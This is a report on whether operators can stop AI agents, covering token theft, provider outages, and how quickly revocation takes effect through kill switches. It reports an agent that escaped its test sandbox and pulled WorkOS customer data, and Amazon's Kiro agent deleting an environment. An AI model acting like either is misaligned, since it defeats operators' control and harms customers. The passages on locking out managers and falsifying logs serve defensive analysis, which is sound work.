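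In the fourth case, the company that lost data had never bought the AI tool involved. Context.ai offered a workspace in which AI agents could act in a user's other applications. An employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel's own Google settings appear to have allowed such a broad grant. An intruder stole the resulting token from Context.ai, used it to take over the employee's Google account, and then got into Vercel's systems. The intruder read passwords and keys that customers had stored there without marking them as sensitive.

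Context.ai had detected an intrusion in March 2026, shut down the affected systems and warned one customer. It learned only on 19 April, from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens, which the shutdown had not cancelled. Trend Micro dates the first infection at Context.ai to about February. Vercel (2026) closed the incident on 16 October and has not published how many of its customers were affected, beyond "a limited subset" and a small number of further accounts. It warned customers that deleting their projects would not be enough, because the stolen passwords and keys could still open other systems until customers replaced them.

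In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) described a flaw, since fixed, in software that developers use to connect agents to tools. In October, the coding tool OpenCode warned that a breach might have exposed 1.4% of its users' keys for AI companies, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). A thief with such a key can run up the operator's bill at the AI company and, if the company also hosts the operator's agents, may be able to give them instructions.

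In November, the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis shut down some of its services after a breach exposed live tokens for all its users (The Hacker News, *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services*, 2026). Chainalysis attributes the breach to an attack by AI agents. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose agents searched the code-sharing site GitHub for OAuth secrets, then used those secrets to act inside the organisations that owned them. Thieves also collect access tokens for AI services, according to Arghire's *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (2026).

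The breach at WorkOS is unusual because the intruder was an agent acting against its operator's wishes. Antipov (2026), in *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера*, describes WorkOS as the company that guards logins for OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), a security researcher was testing an agent's hacking skills when it escaped its isolated environment and entered an internal WorkOS tool through four security gaps. The first access was on 25 October, and WorkOS noticed on 30 October, when the agent retrieved customer records in bulk. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) also attributes the breach to the escaped agent, but this explanation depends on what the researcher told the company. The tool belonged to WorkOS's sales and customer-facing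 teams, so the breach is not evidence that anyone could forge WorkOS's tokens.

### What an intruder could do to the stop

Where intruders abused their access in the four main cases, the accounts describe stolen data and no attempt to interfere with an agent's controls. But some of the same access would have allowed it. Suppose the pump firm's duty manager sees strange orders and disables the purchasing agent's account at the identity provider. The result depends on what the intruder has:

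| The intruder has | What disabling the agent's account does | What ends the intruder's access |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent's token | Usually prevents renewal, but the copy may work until it expires | Revoking the token at every service that accepts it |
| The identity provider's signing key | Nothing, at services that check only the signature | The identity provider withdrawing the key |
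| An administrator role | Stops the agent until the intruder enables it again | Removing the role and everything the intruder created with it |

If the manager also removes the agent's permission to place orders in cloud IAM, the ordering tool will refuse a forged token in the agent's name. The holder of the signing key can instead forge one in a buyer's name. The firm cannot withdraw the key, because it belongs to the identity provider. Withdrawing it would cancel even the real tokens signed with it. In 2023, Microsoft also had to clear stored data from several other systems before tokens signed with the stolen key stopped working.

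An intruder with an administrator role could disable the manager's account before she acts, locking her out of the admin console, or remove her right to change the agent's permissions. In the Entra ID case, an attacker could have created their own administrator accounts and extended their control to the customer's servers in Microsoft's cloud. If the pump firm had used Microsoft for both identity and cloud, that one flaw would have exposed the agent's login, the manager's login and the list of what each may do.

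The intruder could also make the records misleading. In the Entra ID case, the log would have attributed changes to a real administrator who never made them. The thieves in the Drift case deleted the query jobs they had run, though Salesforce's logs survived. As with a malicious router, the pump firm's engineers might blame the model for orders it never placed. But because the firm has its own account at the lab, they could check the ordering tool's log against the lab's transcript of the session. An order that matches no tool call in the transcript came from someone else, unless the intruder can alter the transcript too.

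### Separate identities for agents

Many agents use the identity of the person they work for. South warns that such agents often act "indistinguishably from users", so nobody can tell from a log whether the person or the agent did something. South proposes giving the agent its own identity, with a token that names both the agent and the person it acts for. The pump firm could then give the agent fewer permissions than the buyer has, and disable it without locking out the buyer.

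Giving agents separate identities with narrow permissions would probably have reduced the damage at Vercel. Context.ai's agents had an employee's broad access to a company account, and an identity that could open only one folder would have been much less useful to a thief. But a separate identity doesn't prevent theft. Drift had its own connection to each customer's Salesforce account, and the thieves used that. Permissions also stay narrow only if people grant them carefully, and South expects users to face thousands of requests from agents and start approving them by reflex.

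The operator still has to trust the identity provider and the cloud company that stores the permissions. The identity provider can sign a token for the agent as easily as for the buyer.

### Hardware-bound keys

Identity providers can keep their signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens on request and is built never to release the key. This stops an intruder from copying the key, but one who gets deep enough into the provider's systems may still be able to use the device to sign tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends this kind of isolated storage but accepts that traditional modules may not be workable at some scales.

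Agents can have protected keys too. An ordinary token works for whoever holds it, but a bound token also requires a private key, which the agent can keep in a chip that doesn't release it. A thief who copies the token can't use it without the chip. The Drift thefts would probably have failed if Salesloft had used bound tokens with keys in hardware and Salesforce had accepted only those. Binding would not have stopped the 2023 intruders, because anyone with the signing key can issue a token bound to their own key.

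Restricting where a token can be used is simpler. The Drift thieves also tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce account. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*, the attempt failed because it came from an internet address that Okta had not approved. The pump firm could set the same restriction, but its agent's loop runs at the lab, so the firm would have to approve the lab's addresses. If the lab's customers share those addresses, the restriction would also let in requests from their agents.

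The Board also recommends that cloud companies replace signing keys often, for example monthly, use separate keys for separate customers, and record every token they issue so that they can reject any token they did not issue. Google already relies on such records where it can. Checking tokens against these records would have exposed the forged tokens of 2023, but the Board notes that this method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's identity provider. An agent whose tools come from several companies uses such services.

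Even with all these measures, the pump firm would still have to trust the chip makers, and trust the identity provider to sign only what it should. The agent's key would be on the lab's machines, so the firm would also have to trust the lab not to use it for anything else.

### Attestation

A valid token names an agent but doesn't prove what software is running under that name. Attestation provides that proof. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose a version for agents that call other organisations' tools. The agent's own organisation runs a certificate authority, which writes the approved model, the approved tools and a fingerprint of the agent's standing instructions into the agent's identity token. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is currently running, and the receiving organisation refuses the request if the report doesn't match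 the token.

In a simulation, Nguyen and Husain tested 14 kinds of attack on agents built with five AI models. Turning on all of their checks, including those on identity and permissions, raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. Attestation made the clearest difference when someone secretly replaced the agent's model, raising the share stopped from 0% to 100%. When someone rewrote the agent's instructions, the share stopped rose from 27% to 100%. The checks added less than a fifth of a millisecond to each request.

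These results show that the comparison works when the report is accurate. The simulation ran in a single program and did not examine the underlying machine or the program files. On a real machine, an intruder with full control might report the approved model while running another. The check also ran only once, when a request first arrived, and it does not detect harmful instructions hidden in the data an agent reads.

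Attestation could reduce the pump firm's dependence on its identity provider, because the firm would run the certificate authority and decide which setup to approve. Anyone who took over that authority could approve a different setup. The firm would also need the lab, which runs the model, to report which model is in use. Protected processors, like those Bodea and colleagues use, can produce the report in hardware, so the cloud company's software cannot alter it. The firm would then have to trust the processor's maker to vouch for the chip, and the lab to identify correctly which model each report describes.

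## What happens to an agent and its controls when a provider goes down?

A provider's outage can halt an agent, cut its operator off from the controls, or do both. Because the pump firm's purchasing agent and its duty manager rely on partly different services, there are four cases:

| | Manager can reach the controls | Manager cannot reach the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running | Normal operation. A stop command works. | The agent keeps ordering and the manager cannot stop it. Example: the CDN in front of the admin console fails. |
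| Agent halted | Orders wait, and the manager can keep the agent off until she has checked it. Example: the lab's model stops answering. | Orders wait, but the agent may start again before the manager can log in. Example: the cloud company fails, taking the ordering tool and the console with it. |

The firm is in most danger when the agent is running and the manager cannot reach the controls. At 20 tool calls a minute, the agent makes 1,200 calls during an hour's outage, and any mistake can repeat through all of them. When the agent halts, the firm mostly loses time. (An agent that runs a cooling system would be a different matter, because halting it could do damage too.)

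During an outage, an error page shows the manager that the console is broken, but she may not know whether the agent behind it stopped an hour ago or is still placing orders.

### Why an agent can outlast its controls

When a control plane fails, running services continue on their last settings. This suits most customers, such as an online shop that wants to keep selling during an outage and has no need to change its settings. But if an operator is trying to withdraw a misbehaving agent's permission, the agent's last settings still include it.

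Logins make this worse. The agent works around the clock, so it usually holds a valid token when an outage begins. A manager responding to an alert often has to log in from scratch, which requires more components to be working than checking an existing token does.

An AWS outage on 13 June 2023 began in Lambda, a service that runs small programs on request, when one section of Lambda grew past any size it had reached before and triggered a hidden bug. The fault spread to services that depend on Lambda, including the one that issues temporary AWS tokens. AWS limited requests to that service, and from 1:13 to 2:11 pm Pacific time, customers who signed in through an outside identity provider using SAML, a common login standard, got more errors than usual. AWS reports that "existing IAM sessions were not impacted" during that time. AWS's web console for the Northern Virginia region, the group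 of data centres where the fault occurred, also returned errors for more than two hours.

On that afternoon, the manager might have failed to get in and remove the agent's permission to place orders even if the pump firm's outside identity provider had been working. If she had been locked out for the whole 58 minutes, the agent could have made 1,160 more tool calls. But AWS describes a higher error rate, not a complete failure, so repeated attempts might have succeeded. Many of the agent's orders would also have failed if the ordering tool had run in the failing section of Lambda.

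### Programs could log in and people could not

Cloudflare's outage of 12 June 2025 drew a sharper line between people and programs. Cloudflare Access is a login product that companies put in front of their private sites and tools. It keeps its rules and users' identities in a storage service called Workers KV, part of which ran on another cloud company's systems. When those systems failed, about nine in ten requests to Workers KV failed as well. (ThousandEyes, a company that monitors the internet, connects this to an outage at Google Cloud.)

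The outage lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes, according to *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025). During that time, nobody could log in through Access with their own identity, but logins that used a service token or a certificate, as programs often do, kept working. If the pump firm had put both its admin console and its agent's tools behind Access, the agent could have kept logging in with a service token while the manager could not log in.

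Several other controls failed at the same time:

- Cloudflare's dashboard, where customers change their settings, offered three ways to log in, and all of them failed. Password logins needed Turnstile, Cloudflare's check that a visitor is human. Google logins needed Workers KV directly, and company logins needed Access. Turnstile and Access also depended on Workers KV, so the three ways in had one weak point.
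- WARP, a program that connects staff devices to Cloudflare's network, has an emergency override for disconnecting them. The override also depended on Workers KV and was unavailable.
- Access could not process updates from customers' identity providers. If a firm had disabled someone's account there, the change would have reached Access late.
- Some administrators' live connections to servers continued, but Access failed to save the log of the commands. An agent working over such a connection could have kept running commands with no record of them.

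Cloudflare's main API, which programs use to change settings, was the one control that kept working. Customers who had already stored an API key could have changed their settings without the dashboard, but those who needed the dashboard to create a key could not.

Access refused logins because Cloudflare had designed it to fail closed, meaning that it turns people away when it cannot check who they are. This keeps intruders out, but here it also kept managers out. Cloudflare made the opposite choice for Turnstile during the outage and switched off some of its checks so that visitors could get through, which meant that an attacker might reuse a valid pass.

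All requests to Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running AI models, failed in the same outage, so an agent whose model ran there could not have continued. The Cloudflare products a customer used, and what it used them for, determined which of the four cases it was in.

### AWS, October 2025

AWS's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 lasted about fourteen and a half hours and began with an empty address record. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. To find it, they look up its name in DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numeric addresses. In its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, AWS explains how its own automation erased the record:

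1. A planning program writes lists of working addresses, and three copies of a second program publish them.
2. One copy checked that its list was newer than the published one, but then ran unusually slowly.
3. Another copy published a much newer list and began to delete old ones.
4. The slow copy published its old list over the newer one, because its earlier check was by now out of date.
5. The other copy then deleted that old list, although it was now the live one, and DynamoDB's record was left with no addresses.

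The automation could not repair the record, so engineers did it by hand. By then the fault had spread, and the outage had three overlapping phases:

| Pacific time | What failed |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | Customers and other AWS services could not open new connections to DynamoDB |
| 2:25 am to 10:36 am | New rented servers failed to start, and some that started later had connection problems until 1:50 pm |
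| 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | Some load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, had more connection errors |

Customers had trouble signing in to AWS from 11:51 pm to 1:25 am. Logins with AWS's own user accounts failed more often than usual, and customers who had set up AWS's central login service in Northern Virginia could not sign in through it. People who used a root login, the master login of an AWS account, got errors when opening the console for other regions, as did some who signed in through an outside identity provider. A firm with all its servers in Europe could therefore have lost access because of a database in Virginia, and a root login it kept for emergencies could have failed along with its everyday logins.

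The service that issues temporary tokens had errors until 1:19 am and again from 8:31 to 9:59 am. Until 1:20 am, customers of Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data, could not run queries with their IAM logins anywhere in the world, because Redshift looked up users' groups through a part of IAM in Northern Virginia. Outside that region, logins stored in Redshift itself still worked, so an agent with one could have kept reading data while an agent that used IAM could not. AWS does not report whether customers could still withdraw permissions during the outage, which the pump firm would most need to know.

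An operator can also stop an agent on a rented machine by switching off its server, but this may also have been slow during the outage. Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout. But AWS's management system has to check in with each physical machine every few minutes, and those checks depended on DynamoDB. When they failed for long enough, the system had to re-establish contact with the machine before it could process further changes to its servers, such as a shutdown. AWS gradually lost contact with machines until 2:24 am and had restored it with all of them by 5:28 am.

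Customers also could not open support cases until 2:40 am. AWS had prepared a standby in another region and a way to bypass an account-checking system if it stopped responding. But the system instead returned wrong responses, which blocked legitimate customers.

Some running systems did eventually stop. When login credentials on certain Redshift machines expired, AWS's automation tried to replace the machines, but new servers would not start. An agent can similarly lose access to its tools, without anyone intervening, if its token expires while the service that renews tokens is down. A long outage can therefore halt an agent in the dangerous case, but the agent can keep using its tools until its token expires.

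### When the CDN itself fails

On 18 November 2025, a change to a Cloudflare database's permissions doubled the size of a file that helps tell bots from people. Cloudflare sent the file to machines across its network, where it exceeded a size limit and crashed the software that routes traffic, so many customers' sites returned error pages. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors, and all systems were normal by 17:06.

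In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Cloudflare's chief executive Matthew Prince (2025) reports that people already logged in through Access were unaffected, but most new logins failed until 13:05. AWS had the same split between old and new logins in 2023. Changes to Access settings either failed or took effect very slowly. A manager with an open session could have kept using it if the site behind it still loaded, but could not have relied on a new Access rule to shut out the agent.

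The pump firm's console is behind a CDN, so its manager could have lost access to it in one of two ways. Sites on Cloudflare's newer routing software showed error pages. Sites on the older software still loaded, but Cloudflare scored every visitor as a bot, so sites that blocked bots also blocked many people, who could have included a manager trying to stop an agent.

A firm would normally change a setting in Cloudflare's dashboard to take its console out from behind Cloudflare. But the dashboard's login page needed Turnstile, so most customers who were not already logged in could not get into the dashboard either. The dashboard had trouble from 11:30 to 13:10, and again from 14:40 to 15:30, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed it. A halted agent with unreachable controls is therefore not entirely safe. Most traffic had recovered by 14:30, so an agent that depended on Cloudflare's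 network could have been back at work by then, while its operator might still have been unable to change the Cloudflare settings an hour later.

Even a provider's own engineers can find it hard to identify the cause of such a failure. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs entirely on other companies' systems, coincidentally went down at the same time. A customer has even less information. If the pump firm's manager cannot log in while strange orders are going out, a provider may have failed, or an intruder with an administrator role may have disabled her account.

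### Settings that nobody can change

Cloudflare had a failure more confined to the control plane on 12 September 2025. A bug made the dashboard send the same request repeatedly, which overloaded the service that authorizes API requests. According to Cloudflare (2025), the dashboard had serious trouble for all 75 minutes of the incident and the API for two periods within it, the second caused by an attempted repair. Services on Cloudflare's network were not affected.

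Customers who had no settings to change would hardly have noticed the September outage. But a customer trying to block an agent would have been unable to change the setting while the agent's traffic continued normally. In June, customers could use the API instead of the dashboard, but in September they couldn't rely on the API for much of the outage.

The pattern has recurred several times in 2026. Cloudflare's notices, copied in Pingoru's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026), describe 72 minutes of dashboard and API trouble on 19 May. Pingoru also lists a 59-minute incident on 12 June. The dashboard and API partly failed again from 16:03 UTC on 26 November, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026). In all three cases, Cloudflare told customers that its servers around the world were still delivering stored files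 and running security features.

Three days before the November incident, the control plane was reachable but out of date. *Cloudflare Workers API* (outages.live, 2026) covers a fault in the settings for Workers, small programs that customers run on Cloudflare's servers. Programs already running were unaffected, but recent changes might not appear at once. An agent's tools can run as Workers, so an operator who removed such a tool during the fault might still have seen it listed, and could not have told from the page whether the removal had failed or the page was out of date.

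These incidents are common enough to plan for, but the available counts do not show how often they would lock out a particular manager. outages.live lists 148 Cloudflare incidents in the 90 days to 26 November 2026, with a median length of an hour and a half. That count covers all of Cloudflare's products and locations, and many of the incidents would not affect a given customer's controls.

### When the alert never arrives

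A manager who tries to open her console and cannot will at least know that something is wrong, but she has no reason to try if the alert doesn't arrive.

Microsoft 365, the office suite that includes Outlook email and Teams chat, had an outage on 12 November 2026 that lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, calls it one of the biggest in the suite's history. According to Microsoft's final report, as cited in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the outage lasted from 16:20 UTC to 16:10 the next day, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved twelve hours later.

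The cause was a defect in Windows on the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. A July fix had introduced the defect, which did no harm for more than three months. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together exposed it: maintenance had reduced the number of servers in use, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North America was at its daily peak. Servers began to freeze under the load. Microsoft's systems moved the traffic to the healthy servers, which then froze too. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help because the faulty change was months old. When engineers restarted a server, waiting traffic immediately swamped it.

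Microsoft's list of affected services includes several that a firm might use to oversee an agent. Defender raises security alerts, Purview helps firms control and audit their data, and Intune manages staff devices. Kelly (2026) reports in *Microsoft 365 outage* that many customers could not reach Defender. Ticong (2026) raises concerns in *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* about whether critical security alerts were delivered. Copilot was also affected, so some of the AI tools that firms would want to watch may have been down too.

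Teams did better than email, with chats and meetings still working for most people and the trouble mostly in features that rely on Exchange, according to Office Watch. North American users had a separate Teams problem earlier that day, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Works To Address Massive Outage Across Copilot, Teams*. The manager at the pump firm would probably have received any alerts sent to a Teams channel, but she might have read alerts sent to her Outlook inbox a day late, and her agent could have made about 28,600 tool calls during that delay.

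Sign-in probably still worked, since Microsoft's list does not include Entra ID, its identity provider. In that case, a manager who used Entra ID to log in to the lab or the cloud company could still have stopped the agent, if she had known it needed stopping. Public news of the outage was slow too. By Millward's timeline, Microsoft first posted about the mailbox trouble on X more than an hour and a half after it began.

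Cloud monitoring can fail in the same quiet way. During an outage on 7 December 2021, customers' servers at AWS kept running, but monitoring data arrived late and a small part of it was never recorded. AWS ran its monitoring, its authorisation services and part of its server controls on one internal network, which became congested (AWS, 2021). Customers had trouble logging in to the console and launching or listing servers. AWS's engineers also lost their live monitoring, which slowed the repair. To reduce the load, they turned off message delivery for two hours in EventBridge, a service that passes notices between programs. A firm that received alerts through EventBridge could therefore have got them two or more hours late. In the June 2023 outage, EventBridge delivered some messages up to 801 seconds late, enough time for the pump firm's agent to make 267 tool calls.

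Security companies' own consoles fail as well. SentinelOne sells security software that runs on customers' computers and is managed from a web console. On 29 May 2025 the console went down for customers around the world. SentinelOne said the software kept protecting their computers, but security teams could not log in to manage it. The data plane had again kept working after the control plane failed. During the outage, a firm that planned to stop a misbehaving agent by using the console to disconnect the agent's machine from the network would have needed another method.

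Tools that supervise AI depend on cloud regions, as other software does. Cisco AI Defense, which screens the inputs and outputs of AI applications, had an outage in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. When a screening service goes down, agents that send their requests through it halt if the operator set the check to fail closed, or carry on unscreened if it was set to fail open.

### Has an outage ever kept an operator from stopping a harmful agent?

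No public account appears to describe an AI agent that did harm because an outage kept its operator from stopping it. The post-mortems show separately that running systems kept going and that people lost their logins, settings and alerts. The risk of a runaway agent is an inference from those two findings.

Such a case might not be on record for several ordinary reasons. A provider's post-mortem covers the provider's services, not what each customer's software did during the outage, and a firm whose agent bought too many seals has little reason to publicize it. Any one firm will also rarely need to stop its agent urgently during an outage, though this could happen often across many firms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pump firm urgently needs to stop its agent four times a year and that its controls are unreachable for a total of ten hours a year. If the two are unrelated, an urgent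 stop would fall within an outage about once in 220 years. Among 10,000 such firms, it would happen about 46 times a year.

An outage can itself cause an agent to go wrong, which raises the chance that the firm will need its controls when they are least likely to work. If the ordering tool places an order but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may conclude that the order failed and place it again. An agent that cannot read the stock database may guess what is in stock.

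In one reported case, the agent was a suspected cause of the outage. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025, after engineers let it make changes and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. The interruption affected a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending, in a single region. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI, because an engineer had broader access than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. This disputes who was to blame more than whether there was a danger, since an agent with overly broad access can do what its user could do. The dispute is about what caused the interruption, not whether anyone was prevented from stopping the agent.

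## How quickly does revoking an agent's access stop it?

Revocation means withdrawing a token or permission before it expires. Even when every provider is working, an agent can keep acting for anywhere from a few seconds to an hour or more after a manager revokes its access. The delay depends mainly on whether the services the agent calls check for the revocation or are notified of it.

### Okta's kill switch

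Okta sells a product that registers a firm's AI agents and controls what they can reach. In June 2026, Okta's support article on the product's kill switch described a manual procedure. An administrator disables three things:

1. The agent's record in Okta
2. The application linked to that record
3. The authorization server that issues the agent's tokens

The agent then cannot get new tokens. Any token it already holds keeps working until it expires, unless the administrator revokes that token too.

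The third step may also stop other programs. Okta warns that changing token lifetimes affects every program on the same authorization server, and disabling the server presumably does too. A firm that wants to stop an agent this way without disrupting other programs should probably give the agent its own authorization server.

When Okta announced its plans for AI agents, it promised faster revocation, saying it could "instantly revoke all access tokens" of an agent that strays from its task. In its datasheet, Okta promises only that manual deactivation instantly blocks new token requests and future authorizations, which is closer to what the support article says.

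In June, the switch had no automatic triggers. Okta planned to add some based on an agent's behaviour, and until then it advised customers to set up their own alerts and keep written instructions for a manual response. It does not appear to have released the triggers since. Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Okta's product announcements, lists none from September to November. Okta advertises an automated response, built with the security company CrowdStrike, that can contain a suspicious agent process. But this seems to apply to agents on a firm's own devices, so it would not help the pump firm, whose agent runs at the lab.

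However, Okta has made the manual switch faster. On 22 July, Okta (2026) announced Agent Gateway, a relay between agents and their tools. The gateway checks who the agent is and what it may do, then supplies a short-lived credential for the tool. On 2 December, Okta (2026) added a "Runtime Kill Switch". After an administrator deactivates an agent, the gateway refuses its requests, "usually within seconds", even if the agent's token has not expired. According to Releasebot's *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the feature is so far available only in Okta's preview environment, where customers try changes before they reach live systems.

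The gateway can quickly refuse only the requests that pass through it. According to Okta's guide to agent statuses, deactivating an agent does not change its credentials, and an administrator cannot deactivate an agent's only public key. If the purchasing agent also held a password for a supplier's website and could reach that site directly, it could still order seals there.

The gateway also gives the manager some evidence that the stop worked. Since November, Okta (2026) has logged each request that the gateway refuses because an administrator deactivated the agent after it got its token. A run of refusals shows that the agent is still sending requests and the gateway is blocking them. An empty log is harder to interpret, since the agent may have stopped or may be using another route.

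### Microsoft's controls

Microsoft's Entra ID offers several ways to stop an agent, one of which can be automatic. Entra ID creates agents from shared templates called blueprints. Microsoft explains that if a company builds a sales agent for each region from one blueprint, an administrator can disable them together.

| Control | What it blocks | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Disable an agent | That agent's sign-ins | An administrator |
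| Disable a blueprint | Every agent created from it | An administrator |
| Conditional Access policy | Token requests from a whole category of agents | Each token request, once the policy is on |
| Confirm compromise | The agent, if the firm has a policy that blocks high-risk agents | An administrator |
| High-risk policy | Any agent that Microsoft's software rates as high risk | Microsoft's risk detection |

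The last control is the kind of automatic trigger that Okta's switch lacked in June. Microsoft supplies a template for it, but the firm has to turn it on. Microsoft warns that without a policy, Entra ID allows every token request from an agent. Some agents also have an ordinary user account, which a policy aimed at agent identities does not cover, so a firm may need two policies to stop one agent.

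An automatic stop can also halt an agent that has done nothing wrong. Microsoft recommends first running Conditional Access policies in a mode that only reports what they would have blocked. A firm that follows this advice has no automatic stop during the trial.

These controls mostly act when an agent asks for a token. According to Microsoft, Entra ID checks Conditional Access policies for agents at that point, and the controls that govern a person's session after sign-in do not apply to agents. Microsoft also says in a blog post that disabling a blueprint "instantly shuts down all associated agents". But in its guide to risky agents, it says that disabling an agent prevents sign-ins, so an agent that already has a valid token can probably use it until the token expires.

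### Why a revoked token may still work

The pump firm's ordering tool checks tokens without contacting the identity provider, so it can keep working if that provider fails, but it can't detect that a token has been revoked. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the instructions for a product that manages agents' access, describes revoking an agent as a "permanent kill switch", yet a revoked agent's existing tokens stay valid until they expire, just as a suspended agent's do.

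A service that does check for revocation may still rely on an old answer, because many services store the result of a check and reuse it to save time. Babu warns in *Your agent does not log in. SCIM does not know that* that services may reuse a stored result for tens of minutes. Cloud companies likewise keep copies of their permission lists on many machines, and a machine with an outdated copy will still allow actions that are no longer permitted.

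Tokens issued by other companies are harder to withdraw. When a firm disables an account, its identity system can notify outside services through a common standard called SCIM, but each service decides how to respond. Babu argues that many block new logins but leave existing tokens alone. That may be enough for a person, who will eventually have to log in again. But an agent often holds a longer-lasting refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without logging in, so it may keep renewing its access after the firm has disabled its account.

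The firm's dashboard may report success as soon as it has sent the notices. Babu writes for SecureAuth, which sells a product to solve this problem, and gives no measurements. But Context.ai's shutdown in March 2026 left a similar gap because users' tokens still worked. Okta's December release also fixed a bug that had kept administrators from setting up Universal Logout, its feature for ending access at outside services, for Salesforce.

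### What the delay costs at 20 calls a minute

Suppose the purchasing agent makes its first bad order at noon. The duty manager takes 5 minutes to notice, 3 to sign in and 2 to disable the agent. The agent makes 20 tool calls a minute, so it has made 200 by the time she finishes. These times and the token lifetimes below are invented.

If the tools refuse the agent immediately, it stops there. If they accept its token until it expires, the worst case is that the agent renewed its token just before she disabled it:

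- With 60-minute tokens, the agent works for up to 70 minutes and makes up to 1,400 calls.
- With 5-minute tokens, it works for up to 15 minutes and makes up to 300 calls.

If each purchase takes five calls, the agent could in the worst case place up to 280 bad orders with 60-minute tokens, 60 with 5-minute tokens, and 40 with immediate refusal. If the manager acts at a random point in the token's life, half of that life remains on average, so the agent makes an average of 800 calls with 60-minute tokens and 250 with 5-minute tokens.

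With 60-minute tokens, most of the delay comes after the manager disables the agent. An automatic trigger that disabled it at noon would prevent only 200 of the 1,400 calls. With 5-minute tokens, 10 of the 15 minutes pass before she disables the agent, so better alerts would help more than shorter tokens. An operator should therefore find out how long its tokens last before it pays for faster detection.

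Now suppose sign-in fails at 12:05, just as she tries to log in, and comes back an hour later. She finishes disabling the agent at 1:10 instead of 12:10. How much the agent does in the extra hour depends on whether it can still get tokens. During Cloudflare's June 2025 outage, programs could log in when people could not.

| | No outage | Only people cannot sign in | Neither people nor the agent can get tokens |
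|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens | 1,400 calls | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| 5-minute tokens | 300 | 1,500 | 400 |
| Immediate refusal | 200 | 1,400 | 200 or 1,400 |

The figures are upper limits. In the middle column, every setup allows 1,200 more calls, because even a perfect revocation system can't take effect until the manager gets in.

Short tokens help a lot in the last column. An agent with a 5-minute token stops by 12:10 because it cannot renew it. The agent starts again when the service recovers at 1:05, and can run for up to 10 more minutes before the manager's command takes full effect. An agent with a 60-minute token issued just before the failure keeps running throughout the outage.

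For immediate refusal, the last column assumes that the tools check each token with the identity provider and that these checks fail too. The agent makes 200 calls in total if the tools fail closed, refusing it during the outage, and 1,400 if they fail open.

All these figures are for the case where she relies on the agent's tokens alone to stop it. She could also interrupt the session at the lab or remove the agent's permission in cloud IAM, if she can log in to either one without the failed identity provider. Whichever she does, work the agent has already queued or handed to others may continue.

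### Checking every call

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that systems should check at each tool call whether an agent may act, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. They name enforcing authorization while the agent works as one of the two main remaining gaps.

One way to do this is for each tool to check with the issuer whether a token is still valid, which OAuth calls token introspection. The outside service has to support these checks, be able to reach the issuer, and decide what to do when it gets no response. The pump firm's agent would generate 28,800 checks a day, so a service with thousands of such customers might well store the results. If it reused each result for 20 minutes, the agent could make up to 600 calls after its first bad order, twice as many as with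 5-minute tokens and no checks.

A gateway such as Okta's requires less from outside services. It keeps the tools' credentials away from the agent, so the firm can revoke the agent's access without notifying the tools. The firm must make sure that the agent cannot reach the tools any other way. It also becomes dependent on the gateway, because the agent will lose access to its tools if the gateway fails.

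### Short token lifetimes

Shorter token lifetimes require the least cooperation from other services, because a service that checks tokens normally checks whether they have expired. The firm can set the lifetime for tokens issued by its own identity provider, but not for tokens that other companies issue.

Okta does not allow a token lifetime below 5 minutes, even for agents, although it plans to lower the limit. Customers can run custom code when Okta issues a token, but that code cannot set a shorter lifetime. The purchasing agent makes 100 calls in five minutes. The limit hardly matters for an agent that makes one call an hour, but an agent that trades shares could do a lot of damage in that time.

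An agent that works around the clock renews a 60-minute token 24 times a day and a 5-minute token 288 times. Each renewal needs a working identity provider, so short lifetimes turn more of the provider's brief faults into interruptions of the agent's work. South notes that a long task may outlast its first token and need a safe way to renew it. For the pump firm, an interruption means that some seals arrive late, which is a small price for a stop that needs no command. (A lease applies the same idea to the agent's permission to run.)

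### Revocation messages between companies

If a token has to last longer, the company that withdraws access can tell the other services. Three standards or proposals cover different parts of this:

| | What it does | What the outside service must do |
|---|---|---|
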